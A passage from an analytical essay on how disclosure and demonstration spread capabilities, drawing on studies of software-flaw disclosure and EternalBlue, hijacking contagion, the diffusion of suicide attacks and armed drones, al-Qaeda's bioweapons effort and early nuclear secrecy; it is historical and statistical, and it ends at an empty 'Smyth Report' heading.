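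Disclosure changes the incentives of attackers who already have an exploit. A secret exploit is valuable, with prices at the time of up to $250,000, and every use risks revealing it, so its owner has reason to save it for important targets. That reason disappears once a patch is coming. In 2011, attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as they could. Some of the surge in attacks after a disclosure may therefore come from people who already had the exploit rather than from newcomers. Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks but could not tell how many attackers were behind them, so the share from each group is unknown.

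Many attackers seem to follow announcements of security flaws. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later exploited on people's computers, 42% came under attack within 30 days. The rest were attacked later, some after more than two years.

### What the honeypots recorded

The 18 zero-day flaws are unusual because someone had wanted each of them enough to use it in secret. Arora and colleagues chose 328 flaws at random from a public database, which gives a better idea of what happens to an ordinary flaw. They matched these flaws with the traffic reaching 14 honeypots, computers set up to attract attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate visitors, so attacks on it are easy to identify. The researchers recorded the traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

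Attackers tried to use only 44 of the 328 flaws. To estimate the effect of disclosure, Arora and colleagues first compared changes in attacks on flaws in different states: secret, published without a patch, or patched. They then ran a regression that allowed for fixed differences between individual flaws, between locations and between periods. The two methods agree about publication but not about patches:

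| Event | Comparison of changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The maker patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The maker publishes a flaw and its patch together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

*Change in the average number of attacks per computer per day.*

Both methods suggest that publication increases attacks, but the estimate of 0.74 is shaky. It is the average of eight comparisons between successive periods, and nearly all of it comes from three made in January 2003. The other five average about zero.

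The effect of a patch is even less certain. A third calculation, which also accounts for how long each flaw and patch had been public, implies that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day on each computer. Patching plausibly reduces attacks, since it leaves fewer computers worth attacking, but the figure of 31 is not believable, because in the raw data a published flaw without a patch attracted fewer than one attack every two days.

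Patches seem to help attackers start sooner. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, compared with 40 days after a flaw was published without one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from the patch. A patch helps owners who install it promptly, but it may leave others worse off.

Honeypot data is incomplete too, because honeypots record indiscriminate attacks but miss those aimed at a particular person or organisation. The study also includes only 44 attacked flaws, so a single worm can change the averages a great deal. It is therefore better evidence that most flaws attract no attacks than it is of the exact effect of publishing a flaw.

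### Full or limited disclosure

Under full disclosure, someone who discovers a flaw tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the discoverer first tells the maker, and perhaps some security companies, so that they can prepare a patch before the public hears. The usual argument for full disclosure is that publicity forces makers to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combined data from two collections of vulnerability reports and found that disclosure makes patches arrive sooner, which supports part of this argument.

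The largest comparison of the two policies is Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They examined 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya. Mitra and Ransbotham treated attacks on each flaw like the spread of a new product and compared how fast and how far the attacks spread under each policy.

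After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm that had not yet been attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. The attacks also started and ended sooner, but their total number was about the same under both policies. In their summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had also acted earlier, which made the attacks less effective.

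That explanation is plausible, but alerts record attempted break-ins, not the harm done. A thousand early attempts on unprotected firms can do much more damage than the same number later, once firms are protected. The firms studied also paid a security company to monitor their networks, so they may have responded faster than most. A small business without such help could face the same early attacks but be slower to defend itself. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that weaker and poorer parts of society may suffer more of the harm from disclosure.

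Another difficulty is that nobody assigned flaws to the two policies at random. A researcher may be more likely to go public at once with certain kinds of flaw, or when the software's maker has ignored private warnings. Mitra and Ransbotham's detailed information about each flaw helps, but they could not observe every reason for a researcher's choice.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers may deliberately take advantage of periods when security staff are busy. If this still holds, publishing a flaw without warning is more dangerous when many others are being reported, even if the flaw itself is no worse than usual.

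### EternalBlue

Limited disclosure relies on owners installing the patch once it exists. In 2017 many didn't, and the consequences were severe because a tool for exploiting one such flaw had leaked. The US National Security Agency had developed the tool, EternalBlue, to exploit a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Attackers could use it to take over a vulnerable computer remotely, without any action by the user.

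Microsoft released a patch for the flaw used by EternalBlue on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. ISACA's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* reports that within hours people were sharing rules that let intrusion detection systems recognise the attacks, and advice on checking whether a computer had already been taken over.

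On 12 May, four weeks after the leak, somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to another, encrypted the files it found and demanded payment. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. The same governments blamed the Russian military. Ordinary criminals meanwhile used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

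In the month between the patch and the leak, a skilled attacker could have studied the patch and written an exploit, yet large waves of attacks came only after the leak, when anyone could copy a finished tool. A month is a short time to write an exploit of this quality, so some attackers may still have been working on their own version when the leak made that unnecessary. Even so, the sequence suggests that the tool mattered more than the news of the flaw. The leak gave most of these attackers a means they had lacked, so it was closer to the arrival of a new capability than to the release of an overhang.

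The adoption overhang was on the defenders' side. The patch was free and it worked, and it had been available for 59 days when WannaCry appeared and for more than three months when NotPetya did. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched computers on the same network.

Organisations often leave known flaws open for long periods. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018. It found that 57% of them used versions with severe security flaws although secure versions were available. Some did not update even after news of a severe flaw, partly because of the cost of updating. An update can interrupt a service or break another program that depends on it, so someone has to test it first, whereas an attacker can copy an existing tool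 without doing this work.

### How fast and how many in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have become much faster since the honeypot study. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack, excluding zero-days, fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had begun exploiting about 29% of them on or before the day they were published, up from about 24% in 2024.

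The average delay for a recent year leaves out flaws that attackers have not yet exploited, so it looks shorter than it will eventually prove to be. Security companies have also become better at spotting attacks, so they may now notice early ones that they would once have missed. Publication can't have caused attacks that began before it, although it may still make them more common, as it did for the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied.

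These figures describe only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws easier to find, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of 100,000 recorded flaws would be exploited, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. Security staff also have twice as many notices to read to find the ones that matter. The share for 2026 may yet rise, because attackers have had only weeks to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. It also leaves out any attacks that went unnoticed.

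The honeypots recorded attempts on 13% of flaws, almost ten times VulnCheck's share, but the difference doesn't mean that attackers have lost interest. The database that Arora and colleagues used held only about 6,000 flaws collected over some fifteen years, and probably covered a larger proportion of widely used software. Their count also included any attempt that matched a known pattern, even if it could not have worked on the targeted computer.

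### Which flaws attackers choose

Most publicised flaws are never used, so publicity alone is not enough to start a rush of attacks. A flaw is worth more to an attacker when it exists on many computers. In the honeypot data, attackers tried 27% of the flaws in network protocols, the shared rules by which computers communicate, and 21% of those in operating systems, but only 6% of those in applications and 5% of those in server software. Few flaws in each group were attacked, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern fits the model because a flaw in a protocol or an operating system tends to affect a larger share *n* of all machines.

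Attackers tried 22% of the flaws that were public but had no patch, compared with 9% of those with one. Part of this gap may be due to other differences between the two groups, because makers are more likely to patch popular products and some of the unpatched flaws were in products whose makers had gone out of business. But attackers also have a reason to prefer flaws that owners can't fix.

The effort needed to exploit a flaw also matters. Attackers who used EternalBlue after it leaked, for example, did not have to understand the flaw, and the same tool worked on a huge number of computers whose owners had not installed the patch. A flaw that takes weeks of expert work to exploit, or that can be exploited only on one unusual configuration, may be rated just as severe and still attract no attackers.

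Finally, an attacker who already has a reliable way in does not need another. This is probably why the Kryptonite flaw mattered so little to bicycle thieves, and it may explain why so many software flaws go unused. Mitra and Ransbotham observe that attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working and move on to others. Attackers can choose from tens of thousands of public flaws and need only a few good ones at a time.

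Many of the unused 98.6% of flaws are in programs that few people run, or give an attacker nothing useful, and will probably never be exploited. Others would work but take more effort to exploit than the flaws attackers already use. Attackers could start using these without any further disclosure if defenders block the easier attacks or a new tool makes exploits easy to write. The second possibility became much more pressing when attackers took up AI agents in 2026.

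## How do armed groups take up methods that others have shown to work?

An armed group that reads about another group's attack learns mainly that the attack is possible and what it achieved. It still has to find the people, training and equipment itself, whereas an attacker who copies a leaked exploit gets the whole method in one file. News of aircraft hijackings, suicide attacks, armed drones and biological weapons travelled around the world, but their use spread at very different speeds.

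### Aircraft hijacking

On 1 May 1961 a hijacker forced an airliner flying from Miami to Key West to go to Cuba, in the first recorded hijacking of an American aircraft. There were seven more by the end of 1967. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, which includes failed attempts, lists 124 from 1968 to 1972 but only 11 from January 1973 to September 1976. Hijackings rose and fell similarly in the rest of the world, with 19 in the first period, 174 in the second and 56 in the third.

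The rise in hijackings looks like the release of an overhang. Airliners had not become any easier to seize, and since airlines did not routinely search passengers, people could have done in 1965 what dozens of hijackers did in 1969. But the chances of escaping arrest looked better. Police caught 80% of the hijackers from 1961 to 1965 within a year, but only 15% of those from 1968, probably because most of the 1968 hijackers had reached Cuba.

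Robert Holden tested whether hijackers were copying one another in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), using American attempts from 1968 to 1972. Holden's model divides the attempts into those that would have happened anyway and those set off by earlier hijackings. It treats people who only wanted transport, usually to Cuba, separately from those who also demanded money or something else. A hijacking counted as a success if the hijackers took control, reached their destination or escaped by parachute, and avoided immediate arrest or death. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, report Holden's estimates:

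| | Transport | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Further attempts set off by each success | 0.75 | 2 |
| Median delay before those attempts | 60 days | 44 days |
| Share of all attempts set off by earlier successes | 53% | 85% |

Successful hijackings led only to more attempts of the same type. Failed attempts and hijackings abroad had no detectable effect, although American hijackings led to more extortion attempts in other countries.

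These figures suggest how the wave could grow so fast without sustaining itself. If each successful extortion set off two attempts, and such copies made up 85% of the total, about 42% of extortion attempts must have succeeded. Including failures, the average attempt set off 0.85 others. Those set off 0.85 × 0.85 more, and so on, so each independent attempt eventually led to between five and six copies on average. For transport hijackings, the average attempt set off 0.53 others, so each independent attempt eventually led to about one copy.

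If more than half of the extortion attempts had succeeded, each attempt would have led to more than one other on average, and the number would have kept rising while conditions stayed the same. If the authorities had instead halved the success rate, there would have been about three-quarters fewer attempts in total, even if just as many people had acted independently.

Dugan and colleagues studied 826 hijackings around the world between 1947 and 1985. The next attempt tended to come sooner after three hijackings that were close together and mostly successful, but attempts that were only close together did not have this effect. For flights from American airports alone, the estimated effect of a run of successes was about as large but not statistically significant. Timing alone can't prove that later hijackers were copying earlier ones, because weak security both makes hijackings more likely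 to succeed and attracts people who have noticed it for themselves.

A single success could attract many imitators even when the odds were poor. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom money, and nobody has found him since. Landes counts seventeen more attempts by the end of 1972, all of which failed. Police or guards shot three of the hijackers dead, and the eleven who went to prison received sentences averaging 43 years. The imitators knew that Cooper had got away, but one success was little evidence of how often the method would work.

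News could also discourage hijackers. As Americans learned how Cuba treated hijackers who arrived there, partly from some who had come home voluntarily, the share of hijackers heading for Cuba fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972.

Three measures came into force within a few weeks in early 1973. American airports began electronically searching all passengers and their hand luggage, police began guarding the checkpoints, and Cuba and the United States agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the rate of new attempts on flights from American airports then fell by about 80%, allowing for other influences. An order for tighter screening a year earlier had not reduced attempts on those flights, perhaps because it was less visible to the public. Because the three measures began at nearly the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

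Landes estimates that without the searches and the greater risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by September 1976. Preventing each one cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million, not counting passengers' time.

Hijacking might also have been a fad that would have passed anyway. Landes tested this by using the number of hijackings abroad to measure the fad's strength. Halving that number between 1968 and 1972 would have reduced American hijackings by 15 to 19%, while raising the chance of arrest to 80%, from an average of 45%, would have reduced them by 55 to 63%. This suggests that deterrence mattered more. But if Holden was right that American hijackers ignored foreign cases, hijackings abroad are a poor measure of an American fad, and Landes may have underestimated its effect.

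It is less clear whether the new security deterred organised political groups. Dugan and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in hijackings by terrorists. Their best estimate was a fall of nearly half, but it was based on only 123 cases, and they couldn't reliably distinguish it from the fall among other hijackers.

### Suicide attacks

Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia group, began a campaign of suicide attacks in November 1982, and its bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 made news worldwide. Few other groups adopted the tactic quickly. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, used a database of 823 groups, only 50 of which had carried out suicide attacks by mid-2006. Among the more active groups, five adopted the tactic in the 1980s, seven in the 1990s and 28 from 2001 to mid-2006.

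Armed groups everywhere could read about Beirut, and the tactic is cheap, so neither ignorance nor lack of money can explain such a long delay. Horowitz argues that groups lacked practical knowledge of how to organise themselves for it. They had to change whom they recruited and how they prepared recruits, and to accept the planned loss of members. Groups can learn about these changes much better from people who have made them than from news reports.

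Al-Qaeda is Horowitz's main example. In the mid-1990s it had money, weapons and committed members, but its leader, Osama bin Laden, still sent some of his senior people to learn from Hezbollah when he began planning the 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa. He did this even though al-Qaeda was Sunni and strongly disagreed with Hezbollah on religion. Hamas, a Palestinian group, probably learned in a similar way after Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992. Hamas had no such contact with the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, but borrowed from reports about them.

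Nearly every group that adopted suicide attacks had some link to an earlier user. The tactic spread first from Hezbollah and later from al-Qaeda. In Horowitz's statistical model, a close link to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds of adoption by about six. Horowitz accepts that some groups may have formed such links because they had already decided to use suicide attacks, but argues that they would not have needed help if the decision had been enough.

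Religion also seems to have connected groups to one another. Of the 75 religious groups in the data, 69 were Islamic, so we can't tell from the figures whether the tactic spread through religion in general or through one network of Islamic groups. Shared religion wasn't essential, though. The Tamil Tigers, a non-religious group, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, compared with 224 by all groups in the Middle East combined.

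Horowitz's evidence that younger groups were more likely to adopt the tactic is weaker. The pattern was clear only among religious groups. Those up to five years old had a 50 to 60% chance of being adopters, compared with 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. For non-religious groups the chance never exceeded 7.5%.

But Horowitz measured age as the number of years between a group's founding and 2006, so a group founded in 1970 counts as 36 years old even if it had stopped fighting long before. This makes it hard to tell whether youth made groups flexible or whether groups founded later had more examples to follow. Horowitz points out that even the early adopters were mostly young when they first used the tactic. In an exchange on H-Diplo, Andrea and Mauro Gilli suggest that a group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility, but Horowitz notes in his article that the data to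 test this systematically don't exist.

The groups that did not adopt suicide attacks had different reasons. The Provisional IRA judged its operations partly by whether its own members came back safely and whether civilians survived, so a tactic that required a member's death suited it poorly. It may also have feared losing the public support on which it depended. Fatah, the largest Palestinian faction, held back until the uprising that began in 2000. The FARC in Colombia offers the clearest evidence that a group lacked the capacity, since it reportedly tried to adopt the tactic and failed. The IRA's case is more ambiguous, because it is hard to tell whether a group could have used a method it didn't want to use.

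Other researchers put more weight on motive or culture. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, argue that groups turn to suicide attacks to overcome enemies with better technology. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* proposes that the tactic spreads more easily in collectivist cultures. These factors could explain which groups wanted to use the tactic without contradicting Horowitz's account of how they learned it.

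### Small armed drones

Cheap camera drones that a beginner could fly went on sale in 2010. According to West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the jihadist group Islamic State first killed people with a drone in October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers died. In January 2017 the group released a video of nearly a dozen attacks, and its use of drones peaked that spring. Part of the delay came from waiting for better products, because the early consumer models were fairly limited. Still, anyone could buy a capable drone for some years before Islamic State used them widely.

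*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016), published nine months before that first killing, argues that people had greatly exaggerated how easily drone warfare would spread. A country that wants to build advanced drones needs laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that it can't easily borrow from other industries. To use them well, it also needs trained staff, communications and an organisation designed around them. Gilli and Gilli examined three kinds of advanced drone and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt them. France, for instance, spent about fifteen years trying to develop its own long-range surveillance drones before buying American ones in 2013.

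*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) acknowledged that armed groups don't need sophisticated drones, but argued that mortars and car bombs gave them better value for money than drones did. It predicted that drones would keep spreading without making regions less stable, partly because simple defences worked against them.

Many armed groups have since decided that drones are worth having. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. For 58 of them, the first time was in 2025. Attacks rose even faster than the number of users:

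| Drone attacks | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, counted by ACLED | 38 | 149 |
| Colombia, counted by the defence ministry | 61 | 333 |
| African insurgents | about 20 | nearly 60 |

The Colombian figures come from a report in The Guardian and the African ones from ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The 58 newcomers increased the number of groups that had used drones by about 14%, while attacks nearly quadrupled in Colombia by ACLED's count and nearly tripled in Africa, so much of the growth in those places probably came from groups that already had drones and used them more. The two Colombian counts for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, so it is more certain that attacks increased than by how much. Observers may also report drone attacks more reliably now that they know what to look for.

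Rebels have used drones most intensively in Myanmar, where many groups took up arms after the military coup of February 2021. They first used drones that December, and ACLED has since recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by these groups in over 600 places. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, improvised production and networks through which groups teach one another. Suicide attacks spread through similar networks. Myanmar also fits both sides of the argument over Horowitz's theory, since many of the groups were new and all faced an enemy with an air force.

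Uptake has been much more uneven in Africa, where armed groups began using drones later than groups in the Middle East even though they could have bought similar ones, according to Daily Maverick (2025). Two groups there that could buy from the same sellers also used drones at different rates. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, had used drones in more than 100 cases in three years. The Islamic State's West African branch had been involved in only 16 drone incidents since 2014, ten of them attacks.

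Gilli and Gilli were therefore wrong about how attractive simple drones would be to armed groups, but the evidence better supports their claim about complex ones. Kreuzer, in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, reviews ten years of conflicts and finds that the most advanced drones spread to few users, while simpler battlefield drones spread widely. He was checking his own earlier predictions, so he had an interest in that result. Turkey is one exception among states. Gilli and Gilli cited it as a country that had failed to build its own armed drone, but it has since built one and sold it to more than thirty countries. Their claim about regional stability is harder to judge, because a count of attacks doesn't show what the fighting would have been like without drones.

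### Did anyone copy Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers?

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases in Russia with what it said were 117 drones, which its agents had smuggled into the country months earlier. The operation, called Spider's Web, showed that cheap aircraft could destroy very expensive ones far from the front. Daily Maverick describes the war as a whole, rather than this operation, as a source of inspiration for armed groups in Africa and elsewhere, and drone attacks in Africa and Colombia were already increasing before June 2025.

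An attack that imitated Ukraine's Spider's Web would share some of the features that made it unusual, especially drones hidden near a distant air base long before the strike. Similarity alone doesn't prove imitation, though. Israel did something similar in Iran twelve days later, but its agents had been preparing for much longer than that, so Israel can't have got the idea from Ukraine's strike.

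A possible case is the attack by the Islamic State's Sahel branch on the international airport and military airbase in Niamey, the capital of Niger, on 29 January 2026. Reports disagree about whether the group used drones or only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, says that drones would be a first for the group in Niger, but doesn't connect the attack with Ukraine, and airbases were obvious targets for insurgents long before 2025.

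There is no good evidence yet that an armed group has copied Ukraine's Spider's Web operation, although some may have tried or be preparing to. Ukraine had a national intelligence service and months to prepare. An armed group could easily buy drones, but would find it much harder to prepare secretly in enemy territory.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

In late 2001 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought a computer in Kabul that had belonged to al-Qaeda. It contained a memo from April 1999 attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. According to the memo, the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning that they were easy to make.

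Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme is the standard example of an attention hazard. Several governments had already run large programmes of this kind, and histories of them were in print. American alarm about bioterrorism singled out biological weapons from everything else al-Qaeda might have considered. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, also state that this concern prompted al-Qaeda's programme. Its leaders plausibly followed the American debate closely. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, quotes a captured al-Qaeda training manual, according to which at least 80% of information about the enemy can be obtained from public sources.

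The memo is only one document, and its author was arguing for a programme. He may have cited the enemy's fears to impress his colleagues, and the group might have become interested anyway. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, and reporters soon learned that it had also tried to make biological weapons. Officials were partly reacting to that attack, so it is difficult to separate the effect of their warnings from that of the attack itself.

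Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani government scientist and a Malaysian with a biology degree, and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan to develop biological weapons. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work was further advanced than intelligence agencies had realised. But there is no evidence that the group ever had a usable weapon, and it lost the laboratory when American and allied forces drove out the Taliban in late 2001. The project had only two years, so nobody can be sure that it would have failed given more time.

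The warnings that caught al-Zawahiri's attention seem to have led him to underestimate how hard these weapons were to make. His group heard that they were simple to make and then found that they weren't. In the calculation from the third section, the warnings raised the group's estimate of its chance of success well above the real chance. Such a mistake can make a group waste its effort, but it is still dangerous if the group might eventually succeed.

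Lewis and colleagues describe a similar case involving a state. When governments renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and started a programme. Japan had laboratories, trained scientists and years to work in occupied territory, and it later used biological weapons in China. Both programmes began after others had drawn attention to the weapons, but only Japan had the means to develop them.

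### What spread, how fast and what stopped it

| Method | What newcomers copied | How long it took | What held others back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An idea from the news | Typically 44 to 60 days after a success | Airport searches and a high risk of arrest, from 1973 |
| Suicide attacks | A way of organising, usually learned from earlier users | About twenty years before many groups adopted it | Settled habits, concern for members and supporters, no experienced contacts |
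| Simple drones | A product, and know-how shared between groups | About six years from the first cheap models to wide use by the Islamic State, longer for most groups | Probably lack of know-how or interest more than lack of access |
| Biological weapons | A belief that they were worth trying | No usable weapon after about two years | Scientific skill and suitable materials |

How long a method took to spread seems to depend mostly on what newcomers needed besides knowing that it worked. Hijackers needed little more than a report of one success, so even individuals without an organisation could copy the method. A group that wanted drones could buy most of what it lacked. Suicide attacks required members to accept a different way of operating, which a group could not buy. In each of these cases, weaker groups could catch up once they had a product or a teacher, but al-Qaeda's biologists had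 neither.

Four famous cases can't show how often a demonstration leads to imitation, because methods that nobody copied rarely become famous. Aum Shinrikyo's attack got enormous publicity, yet there is no well-documented case of another armed group carrying out a comparable nerve agent attack. The four cases also differ in period, motive and the quality of their records, so the delays may have causes that the table leaves out.

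Al-Qaeda allows a fairer comparison because one organisation took up two of the methods within a few years. It wanted both and had money, committed recruits and few settled habits. It could send people to Hezbollah to learn about suicide attacks, and it carried out the embassy bombings in 1998. For biological weapons, it had public warnings, some published science and two recruits with relevant training, but apparently nobody who had made such a weapon.

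## How much does it help a rival to know that something can be done?

Al-Qaeda's leaders came to believe that they could make biological weapons, but apparently nobody in the group knew how. For a rival with laboratories, money and trained scientists, doubt may be the only obstacle, so learning that something can be done may help a great deal even if the method stays secret.

### What the knowledge is worth

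Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million trying to build a device worth $500 million. Its scientists think there is one chance in nine that the device is possible at all. If it is, they expect to succeed nine times in ten. Their overall chance of success is 1/9 × 9/10, or 10%, and the expected profit is

0.1 × $500 million − $100 million = −$50 million

so they don't start. Then a competitor demonstrates a working device and explains nothing about it. The scientists now know that the device is possible, which raises their chance of success to 90% and the expected profit to

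0.9 × $500 million − $100 million = $350 million

The laboratory has the same staff, equipment and ideas as before. The project breaks even at a 20% chance of success, so the scientists didn't need to be certain that the device would work. A rumour that slightly more than doubled their confidence in it would have been enough to make it worth pursuing.

A demonstration also helps scientists get funding. Even scientists who already believe the thing can be done have to persuade whoever controls the money, and an official can judge a competitor's success more easily than a technical argument.

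Knowing that something can be done can also keep people from giving up too early. Suppose there are four equally promising ways to build a device, and a 50% chance that none of them works. Each way starts with a 12.5% chance. After three have failed, the chance that the fourth works is 12.5/(12.5 + 50), or 20%, and a sensible manager might close the project. But if a competitor has shown that one of the four works, it must be the fourth.

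### Physicists try to keep fission quiet

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep further results from Germany. When he suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

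By March, Fermi and Szilard's group and a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the editors would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan.

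The French refused. They had already published their first result, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the agreement. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany. In April they published an estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The paper's main effect was to make the research seem worth funding, since it gave no design for a reactor or a bomb.

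American physicists began to censor themselves only in mid-1940, as France fell, and the government took no part. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what the journals could print.

By then Fermi had already agreed, after losing his temper, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it would work in a reactor. German physicists later measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Even without the figure, news of a working carbon reactor would have given the Germans a reason to check their result.

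### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940, wanted his country to resume nuclear research, which it had suspended in 1941 for war work, but he couldn't persuade his colleagues or government officials. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans were censoring the research because they had a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

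*Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) describes how American editors published a paper by the Soviet physicist Flerov, apparently because they feared that rejecting it would reveal the secret American nuclear work. But no American physicist responded to it in print, and Flerov called this silence "the best sign of what kind of burning work is going on" abroad.

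Anyone could see that American physicists were publishing less. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice, and that scientists had agreed to voluntary censorship. But only someone who knew the field would notice which subject was missing and understand why.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union asked for sixteen tons of uranium compounds as wartime aid. Supplying them might help a Soviet bomb project, but refusing might confirm that uranium mattered. He sent about half a ton. The shipment helped Soviet experiments, and it did not keep the American project secret, because spies had already told Stalin about it.

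Those spies probably mattered more than Flerov's letter. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Soviet experts had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits secret reports with changing the Kremlin's view. The published literature alone had already convinced some Soviet scientists. In a February 1941 letter to the People's Commissar of Defence, Maslov argued, largely from papers published abroad, that a chain reaction was possible.

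Stalin began a small nuclear programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had trouble getting uranium and equipment. In a letter to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, Kurchatov complained that despite progress in 1943 and 1944 the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory".

### What changed after Hiroshima

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin issued an order, published in translation by the Wilson Center, that put the Soviet bomb effort under a special committee led by Beria. Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could now have whatever he asked for. By the late 1940s the atomic industry employed hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

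Stalin had received intelligence about the bomb for almost four years before he made it a top priority, partly because Beria feared the British documents were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its effort. The news of Hiroshima's destruction contained much less detail than the secret reports, but the Soviets could be sure it wasn't a trick.

The sudden increase in effort still doesn't measure the value of existence information, because two other things had changed. The war in Europe had ended, so the Soviet Union could spare more people and factories. Stalin also feared that the United States would use its monopoly to impose a post-war settlement, which gave him a stronger motive to end that monopoly. In the laboratory's calculation, the chance of success and the value of succeeding had both risen, while less had to be given up to try.

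The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. The Soviet project took about as long as the American one, even though the war had devastated the country and its industry was much smaller. Groves had predicted that the Soviets would need about twenty years, and even in 1949 most American estimates were still between five and ten. Schweber and colleagues discuss several reasons for Groves's error. As an engineer, he thought that industrial experience mattered much more than good physicists, and he underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find.

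### The Smyth Report

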